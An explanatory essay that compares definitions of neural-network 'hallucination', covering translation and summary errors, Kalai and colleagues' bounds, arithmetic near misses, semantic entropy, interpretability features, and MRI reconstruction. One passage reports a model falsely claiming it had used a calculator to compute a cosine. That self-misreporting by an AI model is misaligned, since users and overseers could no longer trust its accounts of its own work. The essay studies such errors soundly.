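# Do neural networks hallucinate in a distinctive way? Wrong answers in mathematics and how they are measured

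## What do people mean when they say that a neural network hallucinates?

"Hallucination" refers to some of the wrong outputs that neural networks produce. Most people know the word from chatbots, where it usually means a false statement presented as fact. Researchers have used it for longer and for more things: translations unrelated to the original, summaries with details that the article lacks, believable falsehoods and, in mathematics, answers unrelated to the question. An answer that is slightly off is a standard hallucination under one of these definitions and the opposite of a hallucination under another, so saying that a network rarely hallucinates means little unless the definition is given.

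### Networks, tokens and language models

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets them automatically by repeatedly running the network on examples, comparing its output with the desired output, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. The trained network can then process inputs that were not among the examples, and it will produce an output for nearly any of them, whether or not that output is correct.

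Networks that handle text work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model may receive the name DEEPSEEK as the four pieces D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters harder to count. Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that takes in a sequence of tokens, uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in it, and outputs new tokens one after another. Kalai and colleagues treat a language model mathematically as a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible response, and the software usually draws a response from those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries.

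A general language model learns from an enormous body of text on every subject and is then trained further to be an assistant. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2025, has about 600 billion parameters. A task-trained network is much smaller and learns only one calculation from examples. François Charton's lecture slides, *Mathematical Discovery*, describe transformers of this type that take a whole number as a sequence of digits and output another in the same form. Their training data are pairs of inputs and correct results. The training objective only favours the right digit in each place and contains no arithmetic.

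A network that outputs only numbers can't invent a book or a court case. It also can't reply "I don't know", because every example in its training comes with an answer. Much of what people complain about in chatbots is therefore impossible for it. It can only err by giving a wrong number, so the remaining question is what kind of wrong number it gives.

### From translation to false facts

The word seems to have come from computer vision, where image generators sometimes output distorted or wholly invented objects. Šekrst (2026) traces it there in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, relying on an earlier review. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that filling in details without grounds for them was a deliberate strategy for some researchers, so the word was not always a complaint.

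The term became established in language research through work on machine translation. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". The best-known example is in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021). Given a German sentence about making inspections more rigorous, the network produced English that began "blood alone moves the wheel of history". Raunak and colleagues call this a detached hallucination. They also describe an oscillatory type, in which the output repeats itself. For example, a sentence about a factory reaching 30 million pizzas came out as a loop of phrases about the United States. Their definition of hallucination requires only that the translation be "severely inadequate", not that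 it be fluent.

Raunak and colleagues complain that the field lacked clear categories, and they adapted a test from the 2018 work that needs no human judge. They translated each sentence and kept it if the result overlapped adequately with a reference translation. Then they put one common word in front of the original and translated it again, counting a hallucination if the second translation shared almost no wording with the first. They ran this test with 30 different words on the 100 training sentences that their network had memorised most strongly and on 100 others. In the memorised group, 51 sentences produced at least one hallucination, compared with one in the other group. Because the test detects only a near-complete change in wording, it would miss a translation with one wrong noun.

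Research on summaries applied the term much more broadly. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the article. Their running example is a BBC report on Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary mentioned "Former london mayor Sadiq Khan". This is an intrinsic hallucination because it misrepresents information in the article, where Khan is a candidate. Another summary called Goldsmith "Nigel", which is an extrinsic hallucination because that name appears nowhere in the article.

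An extrinsic hallucination in this sense can be true. One system gave the year of the election as 2016, which is correct but does not appear in the article. The journalist who wrote the BBC's own summary had also added the year. Maynez and colleagues favoured tolerating correct additions like this, though their data suggest that they are the exception. Annotators checked summaries of 500 articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries that the systems produced. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong.

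Chatbots often have no article to be faithful to, so their answers came to be judged against the world at large. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. For their mathematical argument, they divide the set of all plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and count "I don't know" as valid. They leave out nonsense because the best models rarely produce it, though they show that their main theorem still holds if it is included. They keep the terms intrinsic and extrinsic but redefine them. An intrinsic hallucination now contradicts the prompt, and an extrinsic one contradicts the training data or reality, so the correct "2016" would no longer count as a hallucination.

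### The mathematician's sense

*What is my math transformer doing?* (Charton, 2022) begins with the common criticism that transformers have no sense of whether their results are correct. According to this criticism, they sometimes "hallucinate absurd solutions" where a sound method would stay "roughly right" or report failure. Charton's experiments on matrices lead him to reject the criticism for task-trained networks, and his later work on whole numbers supports the same conclusion. In the lecture slides, he describes hallucination in language models as failing at random and making irrelevant predictions. For science, he would prefer failures on identifiable inputs and wrong answers close to the right ones.

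One part can hold without the other. Suppose a network gives exactly double the right answer whenever the input has some property. Its answers are not close to the right ones, but they are not random either. Such an error is rule-governed, meaning that one can predict it from the input. A near miss is an output close to the correct one by some stated measure of distance, whether or not it follows a rule. The hallucination that Charton has in mind is a third kind of error, an absurd output with no detectable relation to the correct answer.

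### Attempts at a single definition

Several recent papers try to clarify what the term means. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example that researchers would classify differently. A model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who studies factual questions would call it true.

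Their remedy is to make everyone state what counts as the truth by specifying a reference world *W* (a document, a database, the rules of a game), the part of it that is relevant to the input *x*, and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources. Together these fix a function *T* that labels any single claim true, false or unknown. An output *y* contains a hallucination if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c* that it makes. This suits arithmetic, where the reference world is about as clear as it can be. Although the definition is called "unified", it does not fully match older usage. The article on Goldsmith neither confirms nor denies the year 2016, so the label would naturally be "unknown". Maynez and colleagues would count the year as a hallucination, but under this definition it is one only if we stipulate that everything the article omits is false.

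*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, keeps closer to the older idea. It defines a hallucination as content that "lacks support under the task's stated reference frame", whether or not the content is true. It also separates hallucination from deception, which requires evidence of deliberate concealment. The survey is about models that write out their reasoning, so it matters whether one judges the final answer or each step. Suppose a model multiplies 7 by 8 by writing that 7 × 7 is 48 and that adding 8 gives 56. The answer is right, but the first step is false and the second adds the wrong number. Both Yu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues would find a hallucination in this output.

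In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) make the strictest proposal, which is to use the word only for confident error. "Confident" here means that the response does not openly express doubt. They drop plausibility as a separate requirement because current models are so fluent that almost any output sounds plausible. They examined papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In a small survey of 24 first authors, all but one thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own paper had done so.

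### Seven times eight

A simple multiplication illustrates the disagreement. A network is asked for 7 × 8 and returns one of four outputs other than 56. The senses of "hallucinate" from translation and summarisation assume a source text, so for them the question has to serve as the source.

| Whose sense | What counts | 55 | 56,000 | "giraffe" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raunak and colleagues | Detached from the source | No | No | Yes | No |
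| Maynez and colleagues | Unsupported by the source | Yes, intrinsic | Yes, intrinsic | Yes, extrinsic | No |
| Kalai and colleagues | Plausible falsehood | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| Charton | Random and irrelevant | No | Depends on the other errors | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | False claim about the reference world | Yes | Yes | No claim to judge | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Confident error | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

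Some of these entries are debatable. The answer 56,000 is implausible to anyone who notices that two one-digit numbers can't have a product above 81, but a reader in a hurry may see the 56 and move on. Kalai and colleagues give no rule for deciding which errors are plausible. Under Charton's sense, a single 56,000 isn't enough to tell whether the network is hallucinating. If the network attaches three zeros to every product, the error follows a rule and is easy to repair. The term "hallucination" fits better if the network does so once in a thousand cases for no visible reason.

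Kalai and colleagues count 55 as a hallucination but not "giraffe", and Charton does the reverse. The first definition suits a reader who may be misled, since 55 looks like an answer and could end up in somebody's accounts, while "giraffe" would fool nobody. Charton's suits a scientist who wants to know whether the network has learned anything about multiplication, for whom 55 is encouraging and "giraffe" is a very bad sign. Both concerns are reasonable, but readers cannot infer the hallucination rate under one definition from the rate under the other. A network that fails on a tenth of its test questions, always by a near miss, hallucinates 10% of the time under the first definition and never under the second.

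Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish errors by size, so 55 and 65 are equally false as answers to 7 × 8. This matters little for birthdays, because few people would care whether a wrong date was off by a week or by five months. It matters more for numbers. The answer 55 is less than 2% off, and Charton's matrix experiments use a tolerance (the largest relative error at which an answer still counts as correct) of 5%, so by that standard 55 would count as correct. Whether 55 is an error depends on what the output claims, because "7 × 8 is 55, give or take 5%" is true even though "7 × 8 = 55" is false.

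A wrong answer can also be related to the right one in ways other than distance. If the problem is 7 × 8 = 56, the output 48 is about 14% too low, much further off than 55. But 48 is 6 × 8, the neighbouring entry in the multiplication table, and a rule such as "lower the first factor by one" would predict it. We can recognise a plausible falsehood from a single output, but we have to look at many errors together to tell whether they are random.

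### The dispute over the word

Many researchers dislike the term, usually because hallucinating means seeing or hearing something that isn't there, and a neural network doesn't perceive anything. Šekrst notes that the outputs of language models arise from probabilities and, so far, correspond to no underlying mental state. Kalai and colleagues also remark in passing that the human experience is fundamentally different. Some also worry that the metaphor encourages people to treat software as a mind.

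Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for "hallucination". Kim and colleagues cite a study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred "fabrication". Others argue for "confabulation", a clinical term for the false memories that some patients with brain damage produce, without intending to deceive, to fill gaps in what they remember. Unlike "hallucination", it doesn't refer to the senses, but it has already acquired incompatible meanings. Farquhar and colleagues reserve it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. When they repeatedly asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, using the same instructions each time, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning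 and errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense. They ask the same question in about ten wordings and call an error a confabulation if no wording or setting produces either the correct answer or an admission of doubt. If the correct answer appears even once, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib case is therefore a confabulation in one paper and a semantic illusion in the other, and Yarin Gal is an author of both. But under both definitions, a model confabulates if it gives a different wrong birthday every time.

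In the multiplication example, a model that answers 55, then 54, then 58 confabulates in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. A model that always answers 55, however it is asked, confabulates only in Kim and colleagues' sense. Charton uses the word in a third way, writing that his models "do not confabulate" because their wrong answers are close to the right ones. Farquhar and colleagues' sense is still in use in 2026. For instance, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulated answers as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent across repeated attempts.

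Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed the word "bullshit" instead of "hallucination" in a 2024 article in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. They use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition, in which a bullshitter, unlike a liar trying to hide the truth, doesn't care what is true. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an article for general readers in Scientific American, argues that ChatGPT is a bullshit machine because it cannot care whether its statements are true, and that talk of hallucination is "misleading and potentially damaging".

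Calling chatbot output bullshit may or may not be a fair description of how chatbots work, but it doesn't help to sort errors, because it applies to correct answers too. In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that bullshit "need not be false", so a chatbot's correct 56 would be bullshit just as much as its incorrect 55. It is also unclear which systems the charge covers. A pocket calculator has no concern for truth either, and nobody objects to its answers. But Hicks and his co-authors also rely on the point that chatbots exist to produce text that looks true, which hardly describes a small network trained only on correct results. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, asks for memorable concepts aimed at specific types of bad output instead of "blanket moral judgements".

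Researchers who keep the word "hallucination" mostly have practical reasons. Farquhar and colleagues agree that the metaphor needs care, but they think it caught on because it points to something important, which research can then make more precise. Kim and colleagues keep it as an umbrella term and want papers to report the types of error under it separately. Liu and colleagues consider the word usable once the writer names the reference world. Otherwise, they argue, if someone announces that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", readers can't tell what has decreased.

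## Is a hallucination different in kind from an ordinary mistake?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations, their term for plausible falsehoods, are ordinary mistakes. They trace them to the same statistical causes that make a spam filter misclassify an email. On their account, a false birthday and a wrong count of the letters in a word differ only in what makes them hard to avoid. Other researchers think that some wrong answers are different in kind, and have tried to identify them by repeating questions, changing the wording around them, and examining the model's internals. Most of this work concerns facts that a model has to recall. Mathematics is a useful test of it because a model may be able to work out an answer it has never seen.

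### Writing a true statement and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues compare producing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. They show that a model that judges badly must also produce errors, and in that sense producing is at least as hard as judging.

The judging task, called Is-It-Valid, divides all plausible statements into a set of valid ones, *V*, and a set of errors, *E*. A coin toss determines which set each test item comes from. On heads, a valid statement is drawn in proportion to its frequency in the training text, which is assumed to be free of errors. On tails, a statement is drawn from *E*, with every error equally likely. The classifier has to identify which set the statement came from, and random guessing fails half the time.

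Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Write |*E*| for the number of errors. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, count that as a verdict of "valid", and otherwise as a verdict of "error". The following bound then holds for every model:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement drawn from the model belongs to *E*. The misclassification rate is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model gets wrong. The fraction |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, so it is tiny when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the absolute difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their true share of the language.

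Suppose the language consists only of statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors, so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.3%. The model also mentions everyone equally often. It has memorised 500 of the birthdays and has no information about the other 500, so it picks a random date for each of those.

As a classifier, this model accepts the 500 statements that it has memorised and rejects everything else. It classifies all the errors correctly but misclassifies the 500 valid statements that it never saw. These are half of the valid items and therefore a quarter of all items, so its misclassification rate is 25%. The memorised statements account for half of the model's output and half of the language, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 25% − 0.3%, or 49.7%. The actual error rate is 49.9%, because half of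 the model's statements concern people whose birthdays it never saw, and 364 out of 365 of those are wrong.

The proof treats statements above and below the cut-off separately. An error above the cut-off adds 1/(2|*E*|) to the misclassification rate but more than 1/|*E*| to the error rate, which is at least twice as much. Valid statements that the model underrates fall below the cut-off. If they make up 30% of the language, a calibrated model must also place 30% of its output below the cut-off. Valid statements can make up very little of that 30%, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must be errors.

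The model in the example could avoid errors by mentioning only the 500 people whose birthdays it has memorised. Those statements would fill all of its output instead of half, so δ would be 50% and the bound would no longer require any errors. But pretraining, the first stage of training, works against this because it rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that people write and penalises it heavily for giving almost none to a true statement. Kalai and colleagues prove that whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down would improve the training score. They also reprint plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining. Later training can change this, so they call hallucinations inevitable only for models that have only been pretrained. They attribute the hallucinations that remain after later training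 to tests that reward guessing over abstention.

### Facts that appear once

Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific lower bound on the hallucination rate from the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

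The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the training data left out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is also about a fifth. The model may correctly reproduce every fact that appears only once in its data. But if it gives a date for a person missing from the data, it has to guess, and it will nearly always be wrong.

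The exact statement includes corrections for chance. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least the singleton rate minus 2/*m*, minus (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, minus δ, where *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, *m* is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, *N* = 100 million training examples and δ = 0, the bound is 18.0%. With one million examples it falls to 7.7%, so the bound is weak for small collections. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that memorises what it has seen and otherwise guesses evenly. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

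The theorem assumes that the answers are independent, so that knowing one person's birthday reveals nothing about another's. Most of mathematics is not like this. Products, for example, follow a rule, and a network that has picked up the rule can answer questions that were not in its training data. There are about eight billion ways to choose two five-digit numbers to multiply, so if a network were trained on a few million of them, nearly every pair in its training data would appear only once. If products were as independent as birthdays, the network would fail on almost every new problem. Facts such as who proved a lemma, and in which year, are much more like birthdays.

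### Weak models and hard calculations

When a pattern does exist, a model may still be unable to represent it. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". It uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it can't distinguish them and makes errors at least half the time, even with more training data.

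"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also attributes letter-counting errors to poor models. DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Assuming the two had similar training data, the information was available to both, and V3 was a worse model for the task. Many arithmetic errors are probably of this type.

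Some calculations are infeasible for any model. Kalai and colleagues consider a model that has to decrypt messages without the secret key. Each question has a definite answer, but if the cipher is secure, no feasible computation can find it. They count the cipher as broken if a model misclassifies at most (1 − β)/2 of the items, where β is the required advantage over guessing. For a model that can't do this, the error rate is at least 1 − β − 2/(*M* − 1) − δ, where *M* is the number of possible messages and δ measures the model's miscalibration. With a million messages and β set at 1%, a calibrated model gives a false decryption about 99% of the time. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but then it would no longer match training data in which every question has an answer.

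The bound doesn't explain some errors. Suppose a network always returns exactly double the correct product, with complete certainty. As a classifier it rejects every correct answer, so twice its misclassification rate is about 100%. But δ is also 100%, because all of its output lies above the cut-off and none of the correct answers do, so the bound is zero. The theorem explains errors well when a model spreads its probability over answers it can't tell apart, but poorly when the model is confidently and consistently wrong. Kalai and colleagues list other causes, including questions unlike those in training and false statements in the training text. Their argument shows that errors of every type can be counted together, but it doesn't show that they all have the same cause.

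### Arbitrary and consistent errors

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations, by which they mean arbitrary wrong answers, from consistent errors because they believe the two come from different mechanisms. They think it is unhelpful to call both hallucinations.

Their experiment used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions. One set, SVAMP, contains elementary-school math word problems. For each question they drew ten answers, grouped those that meant the same thing, and measured how widely the meanings were spread. They checked whether a wide spread predicted a wrong answer. Their measure of success was the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The average over the 30 combinations of model and question set was 0.790. A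 simpler method that measures the spread of wordings instead of meanings averaged 0.691.

This shows that many wrong answers are unstable. It is weaker evidence for two separate mechanisms, because the experiment scored answers as right or wrong without sorting the wrong ones by cause. Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations are a principal category of error partly because their method did better than one that can, in principle, also detect consistent mistakes. How much the answers vary is also a matter of degree, with no obvious point at which an error becomes arbitrary.

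In arithmetic, an unstable answer doesn't necessarily reflect missing knowledge. Suppose that at one step of a multiplication, a model gives the correct digit a probability of 60% and a wrong digit 40%. If the software draws digits at random according to these probabilities, the model gets that digit wrong in 40% of attempts. If the software always takes the most probable digit, the error disappears. But when a model has no information about a person's birthday, always taking the most probable date only makes it repeat the same wrong date instead of giving a different one each time.

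The distinction still works for mathematics, but we can infer less from it about the cause of an error than we can for facts. It can even apply to a task-trained network that always gives its most probable answer. Instead of repeating the question, we could swap the factors, asking for 8 × 7 rather than 7 × 8, or retrain the network from different random starting values. An error that comes and goes under these changes is arbitrary, and one that stays may follow a rule.

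### Not knowing and knowing but answering wrongly

A model can also give a wrong answer to a question it usually gets right. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues separate such cases from those in which the model lacks the answer (*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, 2024). They call any factually incorrect output a hallucination, so their distinction is between two types of error, not between hallucination and error.

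They tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on two collections of trivia questions. Each model answered every question six times. They counted a question as known to the model if all six answers were correct and as unknown if none were, and left out the rest. Then they asked the known questions again in new settings. The mildest only told the model to be factual and precise, and the harshest placed three wrongly answered questions before the real one. The models now got between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the setting. One model normally called a solid with five flat faces a "pentahedron", but answered "pentagon" after an instruction to be truthful.

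Next, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to answer factually regardless of problems in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the errors on unknown ones. They also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to distinguish correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. It was right roughly 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

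Part of the striking difference in how well the instruction worked follows from how the questions were chosen. A "known" question is by definition one that the model answers correctly under some prompt, so it is not very surprising that another prompt can restore the answer. In a somewhat more independent follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) altered the models' internal activity directly, a technique called steering. This reduced errors on known questions by up to 22%, and errors on unknown ones by less than 8%. They also found that models sometimes gave a wrong answer with high certainty even though they had the right one. The rate of such errors ranged from 9% to 43%. Ignorance and uncertainty therefore differ, and a test that detects only unstable answers will miss some errors on both known and unknown questions.

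Neither experiment involved calculation, where "knowing the answer" is harder to define. In the 2024 experiment the models had to answer within five tokens, which is enough for "polar bear" but not for showing any working. Under that limit, a model might get the product of two four-digit numbers wrong six times out of six, then get it right when it can write out the long multiplication. The test would label the product as unknown, although the model has a method for finding it.

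For mathematics we would have to replace "knows the answer" with "can reach the answer under stated conditions", and say how much working the model may do. The distinction between ignorance and a slip is then still useful, because a model without a method needs training or a calculator, while one that has a method and slips may only need more space for working or a check. But the distinction depends on the conditions, so the same wrong answer to a multiplication can count as ignorance in one experiment and as a slip in another.

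### Signals of knowing inside the model

If a model can have an answer and fail to give it, the model might contain an internal signal of whether it has the answer. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described such a signal on their research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by breaking its internal activity into "features", patterns they could label by looking at the texts that activate each one.

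In conversations with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. "Known answer" features, for people and topics the model has a lot of information about, suppress them. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise, it apologises and says it has no record of such a person. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin case, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened those features in the Jordan case, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply.

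They then examined an error the model made without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. The researchers suppressed them, and eventually the model declined to answer. Their explanation is that recognising the name was enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model could not name one of his papers.

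This is the most concrete proposal for a separate kind of error because it identifies a part that misfires, but the evidence comes from a few cases. The interventions had to be strong relative to the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in Google's much smaller Gemma 2 2B, according to a forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, which gives the proposal some support. Wrong answers can also arise from other internal processes. In a separate study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a model answered every question in a multiple-choice set correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added harmful intent to the questions. They found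 that features for detecting harm interacted with features for refusal and drew attention away from the correct choice.

There are hints of a similar signal in mathematics. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved", which was active for the square root of 27 but not for the square root of 25. When the model was told to play a preschool child, this feature helped produce the reply "I don't know". Strengthening the feature made the model more likely to give that reply for the square root of 25 as well. Without the role, the model correctly gave 3√3 as the square root of 27, so the feature tracks how hard a problem is more than whether the model knows the answer. Anthropic asks readers to treat the result like an informal remark at a lab meeting.

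"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also compares two calculations. For the square root of 0.64, it traces how the model computed the root of 64 and reached the right answer. For the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The paper found no sign of a real calculation, although its method may have missed one. The claim about the calculator is a fabrication whether or not the number is right. The paper does not report that a "known answer" signal misfired here, so the case doesn't show that the Karpathy explanation applies to mathematics.

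Their work also makes it harder to separate recall from calculation. One feature handles adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was active for 36 + 59, and also when the model was about to write the year of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model had calculated a year that a reader would assume it remembered, so a wrong date in a reference can be an arithmetic error.

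A task-trained network that can output only numbers cannot decline to answer, so its errors can't come from a suppressed refusal. It may still contain some information about whether its answer is reliable.

### Bad data and bad reasoning

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, divide hallucinations by origin. Data-driven ones come from flaws or gaps in what the model learned in training, and reasoning-driven ones come from failures while it is producing the answer. They report that 1,946 of 1,985 wrong outputs (about 98%) on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, were reasoning errors. (They give the number of factual errors as 19, but 1,985 minus 1,946 is 39.) On Natural, a set of general instructions, 88.9% of 3,499 errors were reasoning errors.

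They also give the distinction a mathematical form. Represent each answer as a point in space, and write *u*\* for the correct answer, *u* for the model's answer and *m* for the average of all the answers that the model might give. Then

distance(*u*\*, *u*) ≤ distance(*u*\*, *m*) + distance(*u*, *m*)

Zeng and colleagues call the first distance on the right the data-driven term and the second the reasoning-driven term. The inequality is the ordinary rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and it holds for darts as well as for language models. In darts, one term measures how far the player's average throw is from the target, and the other measures how far a particular throw is from that average.

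A simple multiplication shows that the formula doesn't match the verbal description. Suppose a model always lowers the first factor by one, so it answers 48 whenever it is asked for 7 × 8. If we use the numbers themselves as the points, its average answer is also 48, so the reasoning-driven term is zero and the whole error of 8 counts as data-driven. But anyone who read the working would call it a mistake in reasoning. The formula separates consistent error from scatter, which is close to the distinction that Farquhar and colleagues draw.

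Zeng and colleagues combine estimates of the data-driven and reasoning-driven terms into a single score for detecting hallucinations. They compared it with eleven other methods on ten sets of tasks and nine models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its best reported results were about 0.82 on MATH-500 and 0.85 on RAGTruth, a set of questions with source documents. The data-driven estimate had a correlation of 0.84 with a reading task and 0.42 with MATH-500, while the reasoning-driven estimate had correlations of 0.39 and 0.88. These figures suggest that models go wrong in different ways in mathematics and reading. They don't show that an individual wrong answer belongs to one type or the other, and the combined score can flag an error without identifying its type.

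The verbal distinction applies to written mathematics, where a proof can fail because it relies on a false theorem or because it draws a wrong conclusion from a true one. In their survey, Yu and colleagues separate unsupported premises from invalid inferences, and they record separately whether later steps reuse an earlier error. They add that their categories "do not describe an underlying model mechanism". If recall and reasoning depended on entirely separate mechanisms, some change might improve one and damage the other. Yu and colleagues looked for this in 58 sources and found no comparison that establishes it, so they leave the question open. A task-trained network that outputs only a number provides no written premises or steps to sort.

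### Is any of this peculiar to neural networks?

Most of these distinctions also apply to people. A pupil who occasionally forgets to carry makes arbitrary errors, while one who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger makes consistent ones, such as answering 26 for 52 − 38. People also forget things they know well when they are under pressure, and reason correctly from false premises. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in written exams.

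The misfiring signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more specific, but it depends on a particular kind of training. When researchers on the Transformer Circuits Thread gave the model the unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport as plain text, outside a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball". The model guessed by default, and training as an assistant had added a mechanism for declining to answer. The Karpathy error is a failure of that mechanism, so we would not expect it in a network that never learned to decline.

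Other kinds of program fail differently. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator, would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything outside its range. Its designers know which questions it covers. A model fitted to examples has no such built-in limit and can produce an answer to a question that its training did not prepare it for. This is equally true of a trigram model, which is not a neural network.

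None of the distinctions depends on how large the error is, so Charton's question of whether wrong answers stay close to the right ones needs separate evidence.

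## What counts as hallucination in a model that outputs images or measurements?

A digital image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel, so it contains no sentences that could be false. When a neural network produces an image, nearly every pixel differs slightly from the truth. If we counted each of these errors as a hallucination, every image would contain hallucinations. Researchers in imaging therefore need a way to separate invented content from ordinary inaccuracy. This matters because a doctor can see that a blurred scan lacks detail, but can't see that a sharp scan contains a blood vessel the patient doesn't have.

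*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) uses "hallucination" only for content that the software introduces or strengthens, that looks meaningful, and that isn't faithful to the real object. This excludes blur, missing texture and small pixel errors. Some hallucinated content is visibly odd, and some looks fine until one compares it with the truth. A more exact definition, from medical imaging, depends on where the false content comes from.

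### What the scanner leaves open

An MRI scanner doesn't photograph the body. It records measurements, and software computes an image from them. Taking fewer measurements makes the scan shorter, but then many different images fit the same data. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, describe the scanner as a matrix *H* that turns the true image *θ* into measurements *g*:

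*g* = *Hθ* + noise

Some changes to an image have no effect on *Hθ*. These changes make up the null space of *H*. Any image splits in exactly one way into a measured part, which the data determine, and a null part, which they don't. The software has to fill in the null part using a prior, meaning assumptions about what images look like. A neural network learns its prior from training images. Bhadra and colleagues define a hallucination as a false structure that comes from an inaccurate prior.

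Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum. The true image is (3, 1), so the measurement is 4. The measured part of the image is (2, 2), which divides the sum equally, and the null part is (1, −1), which adds up to zero. A network returns (1, 3), which also adds up to 4 and therefore fits the data perfectly. Its measured part is correct, but its null part is (−1, 1), the opposite of the true one. The whole error is in the null part, so nobody could detect it from the measurement. The network's answer may even have been a sensible guess, if the second pixel was brighter in most of the training images.

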